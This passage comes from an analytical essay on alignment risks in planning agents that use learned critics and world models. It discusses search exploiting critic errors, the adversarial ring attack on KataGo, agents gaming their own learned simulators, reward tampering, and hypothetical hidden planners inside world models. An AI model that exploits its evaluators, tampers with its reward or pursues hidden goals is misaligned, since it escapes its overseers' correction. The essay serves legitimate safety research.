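A planner's choice depends only on the differences in cost between plans, so a term that makes up a small share of the total cost can still determine which plan it picks. If one plan hits a person at the second step, the written penalty of 50 counts almost in full. The critic has the most influence when plans differ mainly in what happens after step H, as they normally do when the destination is on the other side of a hall.

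In the second warehouse, suppose each step costs 1, without discounting, until the robot delivers its parcel and the task ends. The robot stands halfway between the packing table and the orange pillar, 20 steps from each, and plans 5 steps ahead. Its critic learned in the first warehouse, where it could predict the remaining cost from the distance to the pillar, much as the CoinRun critic came to value the end wall. For a plan that starts toward the table, the critic predicts 25 more steps, for a total of 30. For a plan that starts toward the pillar, it predicts 15 more, for a total of 20. The planner therefore goes to the pillar, and checking every five-step plan would not change this choice.

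When the robot reaches the pillar, the cost keeps accumulating because the parcel isn't on the table. But every five-step plan from there costs 5, so the plans differ only in the later cost the critic predicts, which is lowest for plans that end at the pillar. The robot therefore stays there, even though an engineer reading the whole cost function would find nothing about pillars.

### How search finds the critic's mistakes

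The preference for the pillar is a systematic error, but random errors can also mislead a planner. Suppose it compares 1,000 equally good plans, and the critic's cost estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero. The planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate, which on average looks about 3.2 standard deviations better than it is. The figure is 1.5 with 10 plans and 4.9 with a million. Decision analysts call this bias the optimizer's curse.

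If the plans are equally good, the only harm is an overoptimistic forecast. The planner makes worse choices when the critic's errors are larger for some plans than for others. Suppose ten plans use familiar aisles and have a true cost of 20, and the critic's errors for them have a standard deviation of 1. Other plans cross a loading yard where the robot has never been. They have a true cost of 30, and the critic's errors for them have a standard deviation of 5. If the planner considers ten yard plans, the best of them appears to cost about 22, while the best aisle plan appears to cost about 18.5, so the planner usually stays in the aisles. If it considers 1,000 yard plans, the best appears to cost about 14, so the extra search leads it to cross the yard and incur a cost of 30 instead of 20.

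Real errors are less independent than this because similar plans end in similar states, so a thousand candidates might amount to a few dozen separate draws. Good plans also get good estimates, so search usually helps in familiar situations. However, a planner that follows gradients doesn't depend on chance to find a favorable error. It changes the actions in whatever direction lowers the critic's output, even if only the error in that output is changing.

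In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) argues that the critic has to generalize under adversarial conditions. The critic learns from past costs but has to estimate the costs of plans that may be unlike anything in its training data. The agent's own search makes the conditions adversarial because it selects plans with unusually low predicted costs, and some of those predictions are low only because the critic is wrong. Byrnes expects this to get worse as agents become more capable. An AI that can invent new technology has an enormous range of possible actions, which may include a strange plan whose cost the critic badly underestimates.

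Byrnes sees the same problem in the intrinsic cost. LeCun would include a cost for the pain of nearby people, but nobody knows how to write a formula that detects pain in camera data. Byrnes guesses that designers would ask people to rate video frames for signs of joy and pain, train a network on the ratings and then freeze it. This part of the intrinsic cost would then be learned, even though it no longer changes. An agent might lower it by making films of happy people and adjusting the textures until the frozen network gives them extremely good scores. Byrnes acknowledges that LeCun may have another method in mind. But if the intrinsic cost contains a network like this, an engineer could no longer work out what the agent will pursue by reading the cost function.

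Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans with a learned world model and a learned reward model. Improving the world model would probably make the agent more competent, but if the reward model is systematically biased, the agent also gets better at reaching the wrong goal. They illustrate this kind of planning with PlaNet, a predecessor of Dreamer that scores every imagined step with a learned reward model. LeCun's agent instead has a fixed intrinsic cost for the near future, so their argument applies to his design mainly through the critic. In the warehouse, a robot with a good world model would promptly deliver the parcel to the pillar, while a robot with a poor one might get stuck behind a shelf on the way.

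### Two meanings of inner alignment

Byrnes calls an agent "inner-aligned" if its critic agrees with its intrinsic cost, so that the plans it finds appealing are the ones that will have a low intrinsic cost. A badly chosen intrinsic cost is a failure of outer alignment, and an accurate critic wouldn't make it safe. For example, if the intrinsic cost penalizes a low battery, Byrnes expects a capable agent to try to stop people from leaving it uncharged.

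Hubinger and colleagues' narrower definition doesn't cover a bad critic, because the critic runs no search of its own. In a comment under the post, Byrnes calls failures in which every module does its normal job the "obvious, central type" for such agents. He considers a planning agent hidden inside the world model more exotic, and thinks it is unlikely and manageable in this kind of design.

The two meanings call for different tests. An engineer looking for a mesa-optimizer would examine the networks for signs of internal search and might find none in a robot that always goes to the pillar. To check for Byrnes's problem, the engineer would compare the critic's predictions with the costs that followed, which the agent already stores. Byrnes also sees an advantage in knowing which network is the critic and where it is in memory. With good enough interpretability tools, engineers could directly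 compare the values it assigns to outcomes with what the designers want.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go is a good test of whether search can make up for a flawed evaluator. The rules are known exactly, so the program doesn't need a learned world model, and its objective is simply to win. But a search can't follow every line to the end of the game, so programs like AlphaZero rely on a network's estimate of who is ahead.

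In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but had no access to the weights. Its own search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with an early version and moving on to later versions, then to versions that searched more.

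Their first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The team then added a rule against such passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

The researchers trained a second attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. The attacker loses to amateurs, but it lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically predicts with over 99% confidence that it will win, often until one move before it loses the ring.

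Without search, KataGo lost all 1,000 games to this second attacker. With 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97.3%. In 50 games at each setting, it lost 82% with a million simulations per move and 72% with ten million, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Increasing search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 simulations to ten million, lowered the attacker's win rate by only 25 percentage points. This is probably because the network also misjudges many of the positions leading up to the capture, so the search has to reach the capture itself to discover the mistake.

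These results don't fully separate the effect of the value estimates from that of the policy prior, which also guides KataGo's search and may lead it to neglect the moves that would save the ring. Whichever is responsible, a learned part of the program prevents a search with perfect rules and a correct objective from finding a defense that amateurs can find.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was underway. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo using only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it started winning again with a variation of the ring.

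Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. The first was longer training on ring positions, which newer versions of KataGo had received. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The third was a Go program they built around a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's. Each defended program faced an attacker with new training against it. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues and one from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

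| Defense | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| Training on ring positions until May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on ring positions until May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Training on ring positions until December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions until December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on ring positions until May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
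| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses made attacks harder, and some attacks almost always failed once the defender searched more. One attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round defender when the defender used 512 simulations, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending did in the nine-round experiment. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a fully robust program.

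In August 2026, KataGo's developers began switching its training games to transformer networks, according to the project's training site. Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that changing the architecture won't by itself remove the weakness, but nobody seems to have published a test of the ring attack on the new networks.

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the card game Legends of Code and Magic, where search made an agent harder to exploit but did not make it safe. An opponent trained to exploit ByteRL, an agent that plays without search, reached a score of 90.1. When the defending agent searched over plans for its whole turn, the score fell to 61.9 in one version and 69.3 in another.

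The Go results are limited evidence about a warehouse robot, which nobody is training an attacker against. KataGo plays very well when its opponent isn't steering it toward a blind spot, and its training games corrected many of the errors that its own search tended to exploit. The Go results therefore show that serious errors can survive a huge amount of training and search, but not that a planner will run into them by itself. There is some evidence that a planner can run into such errors without an attacker. When Hamrick and colleagues had MuZero search without its actor's suggestions, it kept choosing bad moves that the critic overrated.

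### How the configurator changes the cost

In LeCun's design, the critic estimates future cost, and the configurator can change what counts as a cost. The configurator can reweight the intrinsic cost, and it can also set the critic to direct the agent toward a subgoal.

Suppose the configurator splits a delivery into stages and makes "reach the end of aisle 3" the first subgoal. The critic then has to output low values near the end of aisle 3. But it was trained to predict future intrinsic cost, and it no longer does that when it is set to favor aisle 3. If its output differs from the costs that follow, an engineer can't tell whether the critic made an error or the configurator set it to favor aisle 3.

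The configurator also selects which details the perception module extracts, since only a small part of the scene matters for any one task. If the building was always empty at night during training, the configurator might learn to leave people out on night shifts. The state s would then omit a person in the robot's path, and the contact cost would be zero even with its weight at 1.

LeCun leaves open how the configurator would learn, and the obvious training signals all have problems. If training rewards the configurator for a low weighted cost, it can set every weight close to zero, and every plan's cost will be close to zero too. Training on the unweighted cost that the robot incurs removes this shortcut. But if people in the training warehouse always stepped aside in time, a low weight on contact would get the robot to the shelf sooner without causing a collision, so training would favor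 that low weight. The configurator could also learn to copy settings chosen by human operators, but then it could learn a proxy for their reasons, as an actor trained by copying can.

A wrong subgoal could do more damage than a single wrong action, because the planner would use its whole search budget to reach that subgoal. This argument is based only on LeCun's proposed design, since nobody seems to have built and tested a trained configurator of the kind he describes.

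### How engineers could limit the critic's errors

One remedy in LeCun's design is that the critic keeps learning from the costs the agent incurs. The robot at the pillar incurs a cost of 1 at every step and stores these costs in its memory. Further training on them raises the critic's cost estimate for states near the pillar until the robot leaves. An agent that keeps learning therefore tends to correct the critic's overoptimistic errors by acting on them.

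Overestimates can last much longer than underestimates. If the critic overestimates the cost of the side aisle, the planner avoids the aisle and the agent never collects the data that would show it is clear. Correction also comes only after the agent has incurred the cost, which is acceptable for a late parcel but not for an injury. And correction can only bring the critic closer to the intrinsic cost, so it wouldn't help with Byrnes's film-making agent, whose recorded intrinsic cost really is low.

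Engineers could also have the agent plan further ahead. If the planner in the second warehouse looked more than 20 steps ahead, it would predict that going to the table ends the cost and going to the pillar doesn't, so it would choose the table despite the critic. But the number of possible plans multiplies with every step, and the world model's errors build up.

A less demanding option is to make the value estimates pessimistic. Engineers can train several critics and either use the worst estimate or penalize disagreement, as Hansen and colleagues did with TD-MPC2. In the loading-yard example, suppose the disagreement accurately reflects the size of the errors and the penalty is three standard deviations. The best yard plan then appears to cost about 29 and the best aisle plan about 21.5, so the planner stays in the aisles even with 1,000 yard plans to choose from. Byrnes sees some promise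 in keeping agents close to familiar situations, but warns that the obvious ways to do this would severely impair their ability to learn new things or do research.

Pessimism also fails when the critics share an error. Five critics trained in the first warehouse might all favor the pillar, so the penalty would be small. Something similar happened in Go, according to Wang and colleagues, who report that people have used the ring attack to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer on games against itself, and it still lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. Agreement among separately trained networks is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

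A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed modifying the hierarchical version of LeCun's design, in which the upper levels make coarse long-term plans and the lower levels fill in the details. The main addition is an "altruism controller", which tracks how much of a plan's score comes from social terms, such as people's happiness, and how much from instrumental terms, such as power and resources. If an unusually large share of the score for a whole-day plan comes from instrumental terms, the controller makes the agent reconsider the plan at a higher level or reconfigures the actor. The commenter also suggested having the world model learn slowly enough for people and the other modules to keep up.

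Such a controller could catch some bad plans without a definition of a good plan. But its proposer admits that it could fail unexpectedly or that the agent could tamper with it. It would also miss errors that leave the balance between the terms unchanged. For example, a robot that takes parcels to the pillar because its critic predicts happy customers there would look as altruistic to the controller as one that takes them to the table.

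## Can a world model bias plans without having any goal?

Even with a perfect cost function and critic, a planner can choose badly if the world model's errors favor some plans over others. This can happen without the world model having a goal, and the way people collect training data makes such errors likely.

Suppose engineers train a world model on recordings of careful drivers who always brake for obstacles and stop in time. The model can then predict the next few seconds from a simple rule, that cars stop before obstacles, without using the brake pedal as an input. A planner uses this model to compare braking hard with holding speed, with a penalty of 1,000 for a collision and 1 for hard braking. The model predicts a safe stop under both plans, so braking gets a penalty of 1 and holding speed gets 0. The planner therefore holds speed and hits the obstacle, because the rule was true only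 when the driver braked.

### Predicting what the expert would have done

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, prove that a low training error can't rule out this shortcut. Suppose an expert always takes action π(z) in state z, and the true next state after an action a is T(z, a). Consider a model that outputs

T̂(z, a) = T(z, π(z))

This model ignores the action it receives and predicts the result of the expert's action. It is correct on every training example, because the action a is always the expert's action π(z) in those examples. Real recordings contain some variety in actions, which penalizes the shortcut, but perhaps only slightly.

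To test how real models behave, Nam and colleagues built eight variants of four simulated tasks, with the same physics but different goals. In recordings of Push-T, the block-pushing task, an agent far from the block nearly always moves toward it. In the Avoid-T variant, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block. In Stack-T, the block's final angle has to be different, and in Antigoal the agent has to push the block away from its usual target. Each position and action in a variant is familiar from the original task, and only the combinations are rare or new, so the test is fairer than one with unfamiliar objects.

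The tests covered five models that work from images and three simpler predictors that receive exact positions and angles. All eight learned only from the original tasks. The planner tried 300 candidate action sequences in each of 30 rounds. The table gives the success rates of four image models and one exact-state predictor, whose design resembles LeWorldModel's.

| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | Exact-state predictor |
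|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (original) | 84.7% | 84.7% | 74.0% | 43.3% | 92.7% |
| Avoid-T | 27.3% | 85.3% | 11.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Stack-T | 46.0% | 32.0% | 40.7% | 19.3% | 70.7% |
| Antigoal | 56.7% | 50.7% | 42.0% | 14.0% | 81.3% |
| Insert-Peg (original) | 26.7% | 70.0% | 35.3% | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| Extract-Peg | 6.0% | 24.0% | 11.3% | 18.7% | 16.7% |

Avoid-T only requires moving through empty space, and the exact-state predictor never failed at it. LeWorldModel's drop from 85% to 27% is therefore probably due in large part to how it represents images. Familiar positions can combine into an unfamiliar image, which the encoder may represent incorrectly before the model predicts anything.

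Tasks that involve contact are hard even with exact information. The exact-state predictor's short-range error was tiny on Push-T, and compared with that, it was 1.2 times as large on Avoid-T but 476 times as large on Stack-T. Some variants may also be harder to plan for, so the success rates alone don't measure how much the world model contributes to failures.

Prediction error is also an unreliable guide to planning success. In a navigation task with two rooms, all five image models predicted 25 steps ahead more accurately on a new route than on the original task. But planning with three of them succeeded less often on the new route. For example, DriftWorld's success rate fell from 90% to 73%.

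Nam and colleagues looked for the shortcut more directly by holding the state fixed, swapping in different actions and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. The predictions changed less in places where the expert's behavior was most constrained, such as near the passage between the two rooms. The shortcut would produce this pattern, but the evidence is a correlation, and a weak response can also be correct, since a robot pressed against a wall stays put however hard it pushes.

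The Sensorimotor World Model is also trained to infer which action led from one state to the next, so its representation has to keep the effects of actions. That may be why it did so well on Avoid-T, although it did worse than LeWorldModel on Stack-T.

### Predictions that lean toward success

These results show that models make larger errors on new combinations, but not that the errors favor any particular outcome. For robots, there is a likely direction. People mostly record successful demonstrations and often discard failures, so a model can learn that attempts succeed. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, describe the resulting prediction as a product:

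p(future | scene, action) ∝ p_prior(future | scene) × p_residual(future | scene, action)

The first factor reflects what usually happens in such a scene, and the second adjusts it for the action. Suppose the scene alone makes success 95% likely, and an early release of the cup favors failure four to one. Multiplying the factors gives 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 for success and 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 for failure, so the predicted probability of success is still 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04), or about 83%.

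Yang and colleagues tested 12 model configurations on actions designed to fail, such as gripping weakly or releasing early. Nine of the 12 predicted failure less than half the time. Further training on successful demonstrations from one humanoid robot raised the task completion score of DreamDojo, a 2-billion-parameter robot world model, from 14 to 92, but lowered its score for predicting failures from 48.7 to 23.1. Making the model larger didn't help, since a 14-billion-parameter version scored only 12.8 on failures even before this training.

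Some of this apparent optimism may be correct, because an action designed to fail can still succeed. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful demonstrations in similar ways, to varying degrees, and then carried out the altered action sequences. In their main simulated test, 1,196 of 1,680 sequences still succeeded. They used the 484 failures to test Cosmos Policy, a robot model that predicts actions, future images and a value for how well the task will go. It gave 79% of the failures a value above 0.5. On average, successes scored only 0.002 higher than failures, so the values barely distinguished the two.

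The proposed remedy, CureWM, trains the model further on both the failed and the successful altered demonstrations. The share of failures with a high value fell to 30%, compared with 80% after the same amount of further training on ordinary data. The average gap in value between successes and failures rose to 0.28. However, the model also gave low values to 38% of the successes, instead of 31%.

A low rate of optimism can be misleading by itself. On another set of tasks, the model overrated only 2.5% of failures, but it also predicted failure for 99% of successes.

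In the most informative comparison, which used equal numbers of failures from two sources, altered demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between successes and failures, compared with only 0.014 for the robot's own recent failures. This supports the shortcut explanation, since altered demonstrations show the model that different actions from the same starting point lead to different results. But the retrained robots completed about as many tasks as the others (96.6% compared with 96.8%), so better predictions didn't improve behavior on these familiar tasks.

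### What rewards teach a model to represent

The training signal also determines what information the planner gets. LeCun favors joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), such as LeWorldModel, which learn by predicting the representation of the next observation. An extra loss term prevents them from giving every image the same representation. MuZero learns to predict rewards, values and action probabilities, without comparing its predicted states to real observations. TD-MPC2 learns to predict the next representation as well as rewards and values.

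Suppose a person stands in the aisle in half of the warehouse recordings but always steps aside, so the delivery has a cost of 3 either way. A model trained like MuZero can output 3 for both kinds of image with no error. The gradient is then zero, so value training does nothing to make the model represent the person. A JEPA is more likely to represent the person, because the person will be somewhere else in the next image, but this isn't guaranteed.

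If the designers later add a penalty for coming near people, the first model's predicted states may lack the information needed to compute it. The planner would then minimize the new cost over states shaped by the old one. This weakens LeCun's argument that a change in the cost changes behavior immediately. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point more generally, observing that two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely.

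Value training could also make a world model optimistic, but its simplest form, which uses squared error and real outcomes as targets, has no built-in bias toward optimism. The gradient of the squared error (v̂ − v)² is 2(v̂ − v), so training lowers an estimate that is 5 too high just as strongly as it raises one that is 5 too low.

In TD-MPC2, however, the target for a state includes the critic's own estimate of the next state's value, using an action from an actor trained to choose high-value actions. An overestimate of that value raises the target, and the gradient carries the error into the world model. TD-MPC2 limits this by picking two of its five critics at random and using the lower of their estimates.

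It would be worse to let the actor's training signal change the world model. That signal pushes the predicted return upward, so using it to update the world model might make the model predict better results for the same actions. Dreamer and TD-MPC2 avoid this by using the signal to update only the actor. No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of such updates on optimism. They can't be the only cause, because the video models that Yang and colleagues tested were also optimistic and don't predict rewards.

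### When the model also predicts the action

Some recent robot models, known as world action models, predict future observations and the robot's own actions together. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, describe one from Nvidia called DreamZero. They built it on a video generator with 14 billion parameters and trained one version on about 500 hours of people operating a robot remotely. Its prediction has two factors:

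p(video, actions | past, instruction) = p(video | past, instruction) × p(actions | past, video)

Unlike a planner's world model, the first factor takes no proposed action as input. It predicts what the camera will see next, given that someone like the human operators is carrying out the instruction. The second factor infers the movements that would produce that video. The operators' habits are therefore part of the prediction, and no written cost function compares that prediction with alternatives. Most of DreamZero's failures came from the video prediction. Ye and colleagues report that the robot "faithfully executes whatever trajectory the video predicts."

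Suppose the operators in the first warehouse always delivered parcels to the packing table beside the orange pillar. In the second warehouse, such a model might respond to "deliver the parcel" by generating a video of the robot arriving at the pillar and then moving the robot to match. A wrong prediction usually conflicts with the next camera image, but here the image would show the robot on its way to the pillar, as predicted. DreamZero replaces its predicted images with real ones after each short run of actions, which keeps errors from building up but wouldn't correct a prediction that the robot's own actions make true.

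Engineers have good reasons to use these models anyway. On ten tasks absent from its training data, DreamZero made 39.5% progress on average, compared with 16.3% for the best conventional robot model in the comparison. Some designs also save time by not generating the video when the robot acts, but engineers then have no predicted video to inspect before the robot moves. *Kairos* (2026) describes a model that can skip the video, and *MoWAM* (2026) describes another, Fast-WAM.

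According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, Cosmos Policy uses its predictions to evaluate candidate actions, which restores some choice among them. But the same network proposes the actions, predicts their results and scores them, so one bias can affect all three steps. The high values it gave to failed actions suggest that its scores can be a weak check on the actions it proposes.

Sharing a network also complicates repairs. In a simulated kitchen, Xu and colleagues trained Cosmos Policy on altered grasping demonstrations, including failed ones. Afterward it opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28, and closed a double door in 23, down from 30. When they stopped training it to reproduce the failed actions, it closed the door in all 30 attempts but opened the drawer in only 20. Longer training also restored most of the lost performance. The samples are small, but the results suggest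 that a network can learn to imitate failures that engineers included as examples of what to avoid.

### Agents that exploit their own simulator

In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent learned to move in ways that kept the model from producing any fireballs. It scored nearly perfectly in the model but worse than random play in the real game. The objective, to survive as long as possible, was correct, and the world model had no goal. The agent had learned to exploit the model's mistakes, much as a planner exploits a critic's. Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the model's predictions more random, so that the agent couldn't rely on a particular flaw.

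Besides replanning often and penalizing disagreement, engineers can now check the imagined futures themselves. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate network to judge how reliable each eight-frame clip of imagined video is. The network learns by comparing generated video with recordings of successful and failed attempts.

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) look for warning signs of hallucination within the model. One check turns a predicted state into an image and encodes it again, since a distorted scene often produces a different state when re-encoded. Another repeats the prediction with different random noise and measures how much the results vary. They trained a model on recordings of 200 simulated tasks and found that errors were concentrated in situations with little data. By focusing data collection on those situations, they adapted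 the model to new environments with as few as 50 recorded attempts.

A prediction based on the careful drivers could pass both checks, because a car stopped safely in front of an obstacle is a familiar image and repeated predictions might all show it. Hansen and Wang treat ignored actions as a separate kind of error, and they test for it by shuffling the actions among examples. If the prediction error barely changes, the model wasn't using the actions.

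A different approach is to build the model from parts that each depend on only a few inputs. Nam and colleagues prove that such a model can handle a new combination of inputs if each part has learned the correct rule and receives only inputs covered in training. In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) tested the idea in small artificial systems, using a planner that rejects any action with an unsafe predicted outcome. A score of 0 matches a planner that uses the true system, and 1 matches one that predicts no change. On pairs of actions it had never seen together, the structured model scored 0.18, compared with 0.28 for the best unstructured model. It had this advantage when it received the relevant variables directly. When it had to learn its own variables, as a robot with a camera must, it did worse than the unstructured models.

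### When does a prediction error start to look like a goal?

Reviews of world-model safety mostly treat the risk as one of prediction. *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) classifies faults, or "pathologies", in generated scenes and control actions. Wang and colleagues follow errors through six stages, from data and observations to feedback and updates. The causes they list include incomplete data, biased models, unsuitable objectives and deliberate attacks. No stage is specifically for goals that arise in training. Wang and colleagues come closest to discussing such goals when they warn that a policy trained on imagined experience may keep the world model's biases after it stops using the model. An actor could acquire a proxy goal this way.

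The model trained on careful drivers makes a dangerous mistake, but the car hits whatever is in front of it rather than heading for a particular object. Now suppose every delivery in the first warehouse ended beside the pillar, and the world model learned to predict that a parcel counts as delivered once the robot gets there. In the second warehouse, the planner would find a route to the pillar from any starting point and around any new shelf. By the agents-and-devices test, the robot as a whole would seem to have the goal of reaching the pillar. But the world model would only have mispredicted one event, and all the competence at reaching the pillar would come from the planner.

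An error therefore starts to look like a goal when it makes one outcome attractive and the planner can reach that outcome in many ways. It is still an ordinary prediction error if the model makes the same mistake when it isn't being used to plan. In that case, further training on trips that ended at the pillar with the parcel undelivered should correct it. The world model would have something closer to a goal if it adjusted its predictions according to their effect on the planner, for example by predicting collisions on the way to the table because those predictions send the robot to the pillar. That would require a search hidden inside the predictor, and none of these experiments tested for one.

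## Could a world model contain an agent with goals of its own?

A world model has to represent goals to predict people. When a worker pushes a pallet truck toward the loading door, the robot's world model will predict her next steps best if it represents where she is going and that she will steer around obstacles. Predicting a skilled planner may even require some planning. Leela's chess network, trained on the results of searches, learned to look ahead.

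A world model can represent an agent's goals without being an agent itself. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes honestly predicting what agents will do from being an agent that makes predictions to influence events. Suppose the evidence gives the worker a 10% chance of stepping into aisle 4, which leads to the packing table. A model that only represents her goal outputs 10%, whatever the planner does with that number. A model with its own goal of keeping robots near the orange pillar might output 60% so that the planner avoids aisle 4.

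### A planner inside the part that proposes plans

In April 2025, Byrnes and Simon Skade, an alignment researcher who posts as Towards_Keeperhood, debated whether a planning agent's world model could contain an agent with goals of its own. The debate took place on *steve2152's Shortform*, Byrnes's page for short notes. They discussed an agent in which a world model generates plans along with their predicted results, a critic scores them, and a fixed reward trains the critic. The reward corresponds to LeCun's intrinsic cost, except that higher is better.

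Skade objected that an accurate critic, which is what Byrnes means by inner alignment, isn't enough. A planner with different values could form inside the plan generator, where the critic has no access to most of its reasoning. It could then produce plans that the critic rates highly but that aren't actually good. Skade thought this might be quite likely, because the plan generator supplies most of the agent's capability and nobody understands how it works.

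When Byrnes pressed for details, Skade described a more gradual process. The world model sometimes generates the question "what are my goals here?" and an answer. Plans that follow such an answer tend to earn more reward, so the critic learns to score the question highly. The model then begins to predict how well each plan would achieve the stated goal. On long, unfamiliar tasks, these predictions may be better than the critic's estimates, because the critic is simple and has never scored such plans. For example, it may score saving 1,000 lives far less than 1,000 times as high as saving one. Training therefore moves the critic's output toward the model's estimate of what is worth doing.

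Suppose a company asks a robot to reorganize a warehouse over a month. The critic has never scored a month-long plan, but it has learned to repeat the world model's predictions of success. If the world model represents the goal as "parcels beside the pillar", the planner will spend the month moving parcels to the pillar. The critic produces the score, but the standard it applies comes from the world model. Skade's gradual version doesn't require a hidden, deceptive agent.

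### Why Byrnes thinks it is unlikely

Byrnes expects programmers to design the world model's training so that it searches over plausible models of the world, a much smaller space than all possible computer programs, some of which are complete planning agents. He also thinks it would be very inefficient for training to build a second planner inside the world model. That planner would need its own way to simulate plans, estimate their value and learn from experience, all of which the programmers have already built outside the world model.

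The argument about the search space depends on what kind of model engineers use. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), Byrnes was much more optimistic about world models that are not deep neural networks, because it is hard to know what a middle layer of a deep network computes. LeCun's world model is a deep network. Even a fairly small network can learn to search, as the Sokoban networks did, although they learned from rewards and a pure world model doesn't.

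The argument about waste seems stronger, at least for a model that predicts boxes and shelves, because an internal planner would hardly improve those predictions. It is weaker for a model that has to predict people, because the model could also use the machinery that predicts their plans to pursue a goal of its own.

Byrnes also disputes that a simple critic has to follow the model's reasoning. He describes the critic as a roughly linear function, which adds up learned weights for the things that appear in a plan:

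V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here x is how strongly each thing figures in the plan and w is its weight. His example is a person considering picking the lock on a cabinet to get the candy inside. Suppose candy has a weight of 5 and getting up while tired has a weight of −2. If the world model assigns the plan a 100% chance of working, the total is 5 − 2 = 3, so the person gets up. If it assigns a 20% chance, the total is 1 − 2 = −1, so the person stays put. The critic doesn't need any information about locks, because the world model has already estimated the plan's chance of success.

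This explains how a simple critic can judge a complicated plan, but it makes the world model's accuracy more important. A planner hidden in the world model could get any plan approved by exaggerating the chance of candy. In Byrnes's account, prediction errors prevent this by training the world model to predict what actually happens.

Another reason he gives for why the critic wouldn't adopt an arbitrary goal from the world model is that a goal gets a positive weight only through its past association with reward. If someone defined "my utility" as the share of the world's shirts that have an odd number of buttons, pursuing it would feel pointless, because it has never been connected with reward.

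That rules out the shirts as a goal, but not the pillar. In the first warehouse, trips that ended at the pillar nearly always completed a delivery, so "get the parcel to the pillar" would have received a high weight. Byrnes's argument therefore makes random goals unlikely in the world model, but still allows proxy goals.

### Does the critic keep learning?

The disagreement depended on whether the agent keeps learning after training. Byrnes told Skade that Skade seemed to be imagining an agent that stops learning when it goes into use, whereas Byrnes imagines one that never stops. Whenever the critic predicts a reward that doesn't arrive, learning lowers the prediction. Byrnes compares this to someone who has always loved jazz but puts some on while depressed, doesn't enjoy it, turns it off and learns not to bother next time. Skade agreed that this defeated one version of his argument, in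 which a critic that had learned to value productive thinking would keep valuing it whatever goal the thinking served.

Continued learning greatly reduces the critic's error on routine work. Suppose the critic repeats the world model's estimate that taking a parcel to the pillar has a cost of 5, when the true cost is 20. If each trip closes a tenth of the gap, the error falls from 15 to about 5 after ten trips and to less than 2 after twenty. If the engineers freeze the critic before putting the robot to work, the error stays at 15.

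But Skade was mainly worried about long and unusual tasks, where continued learning helps less. In the month-long reorganization, the intrinsic cost may not reveal the mistake until the parcels have moved, and the robot may never repeat the task. Continued learning also wouldn't reliably expose a deceptively aligned planner, though nobody has observed one in a world model.

More accurate scores can create a new problem. Byrnes has pointed out elsewhere that if an agent could tamper with its own reward signal, a perfectly accurate critic would score a plan to do so very highly, because the plan would produce a lot of reward.

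Whether Byrnes's assumption holds depends on the agent. LeCun's critic keeps learning during use, but the student driving network in *WPT* doesn't.

### When the simplest explanation contains an agent

Paul Christiano makes a more abstract argument that good prediction could produce an agent. He imagines an ideal predictor that considers every program that could have generated its data. It starts with the universal prior, which gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more.

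Some short programs simulate universes with simple physical laws, and intelligent beings might evolve in some of them. These beings could work out that predictors of this kind exist elsewhere and make important decisions, and might want to influence those decisions. They could do this by reproducing a predictor's past data somewhere easy to find in their own universe and adding a continuation that serves their purposes. A program that simulates their universe and reads off this data would predict everything correctly until the decision they cared about.

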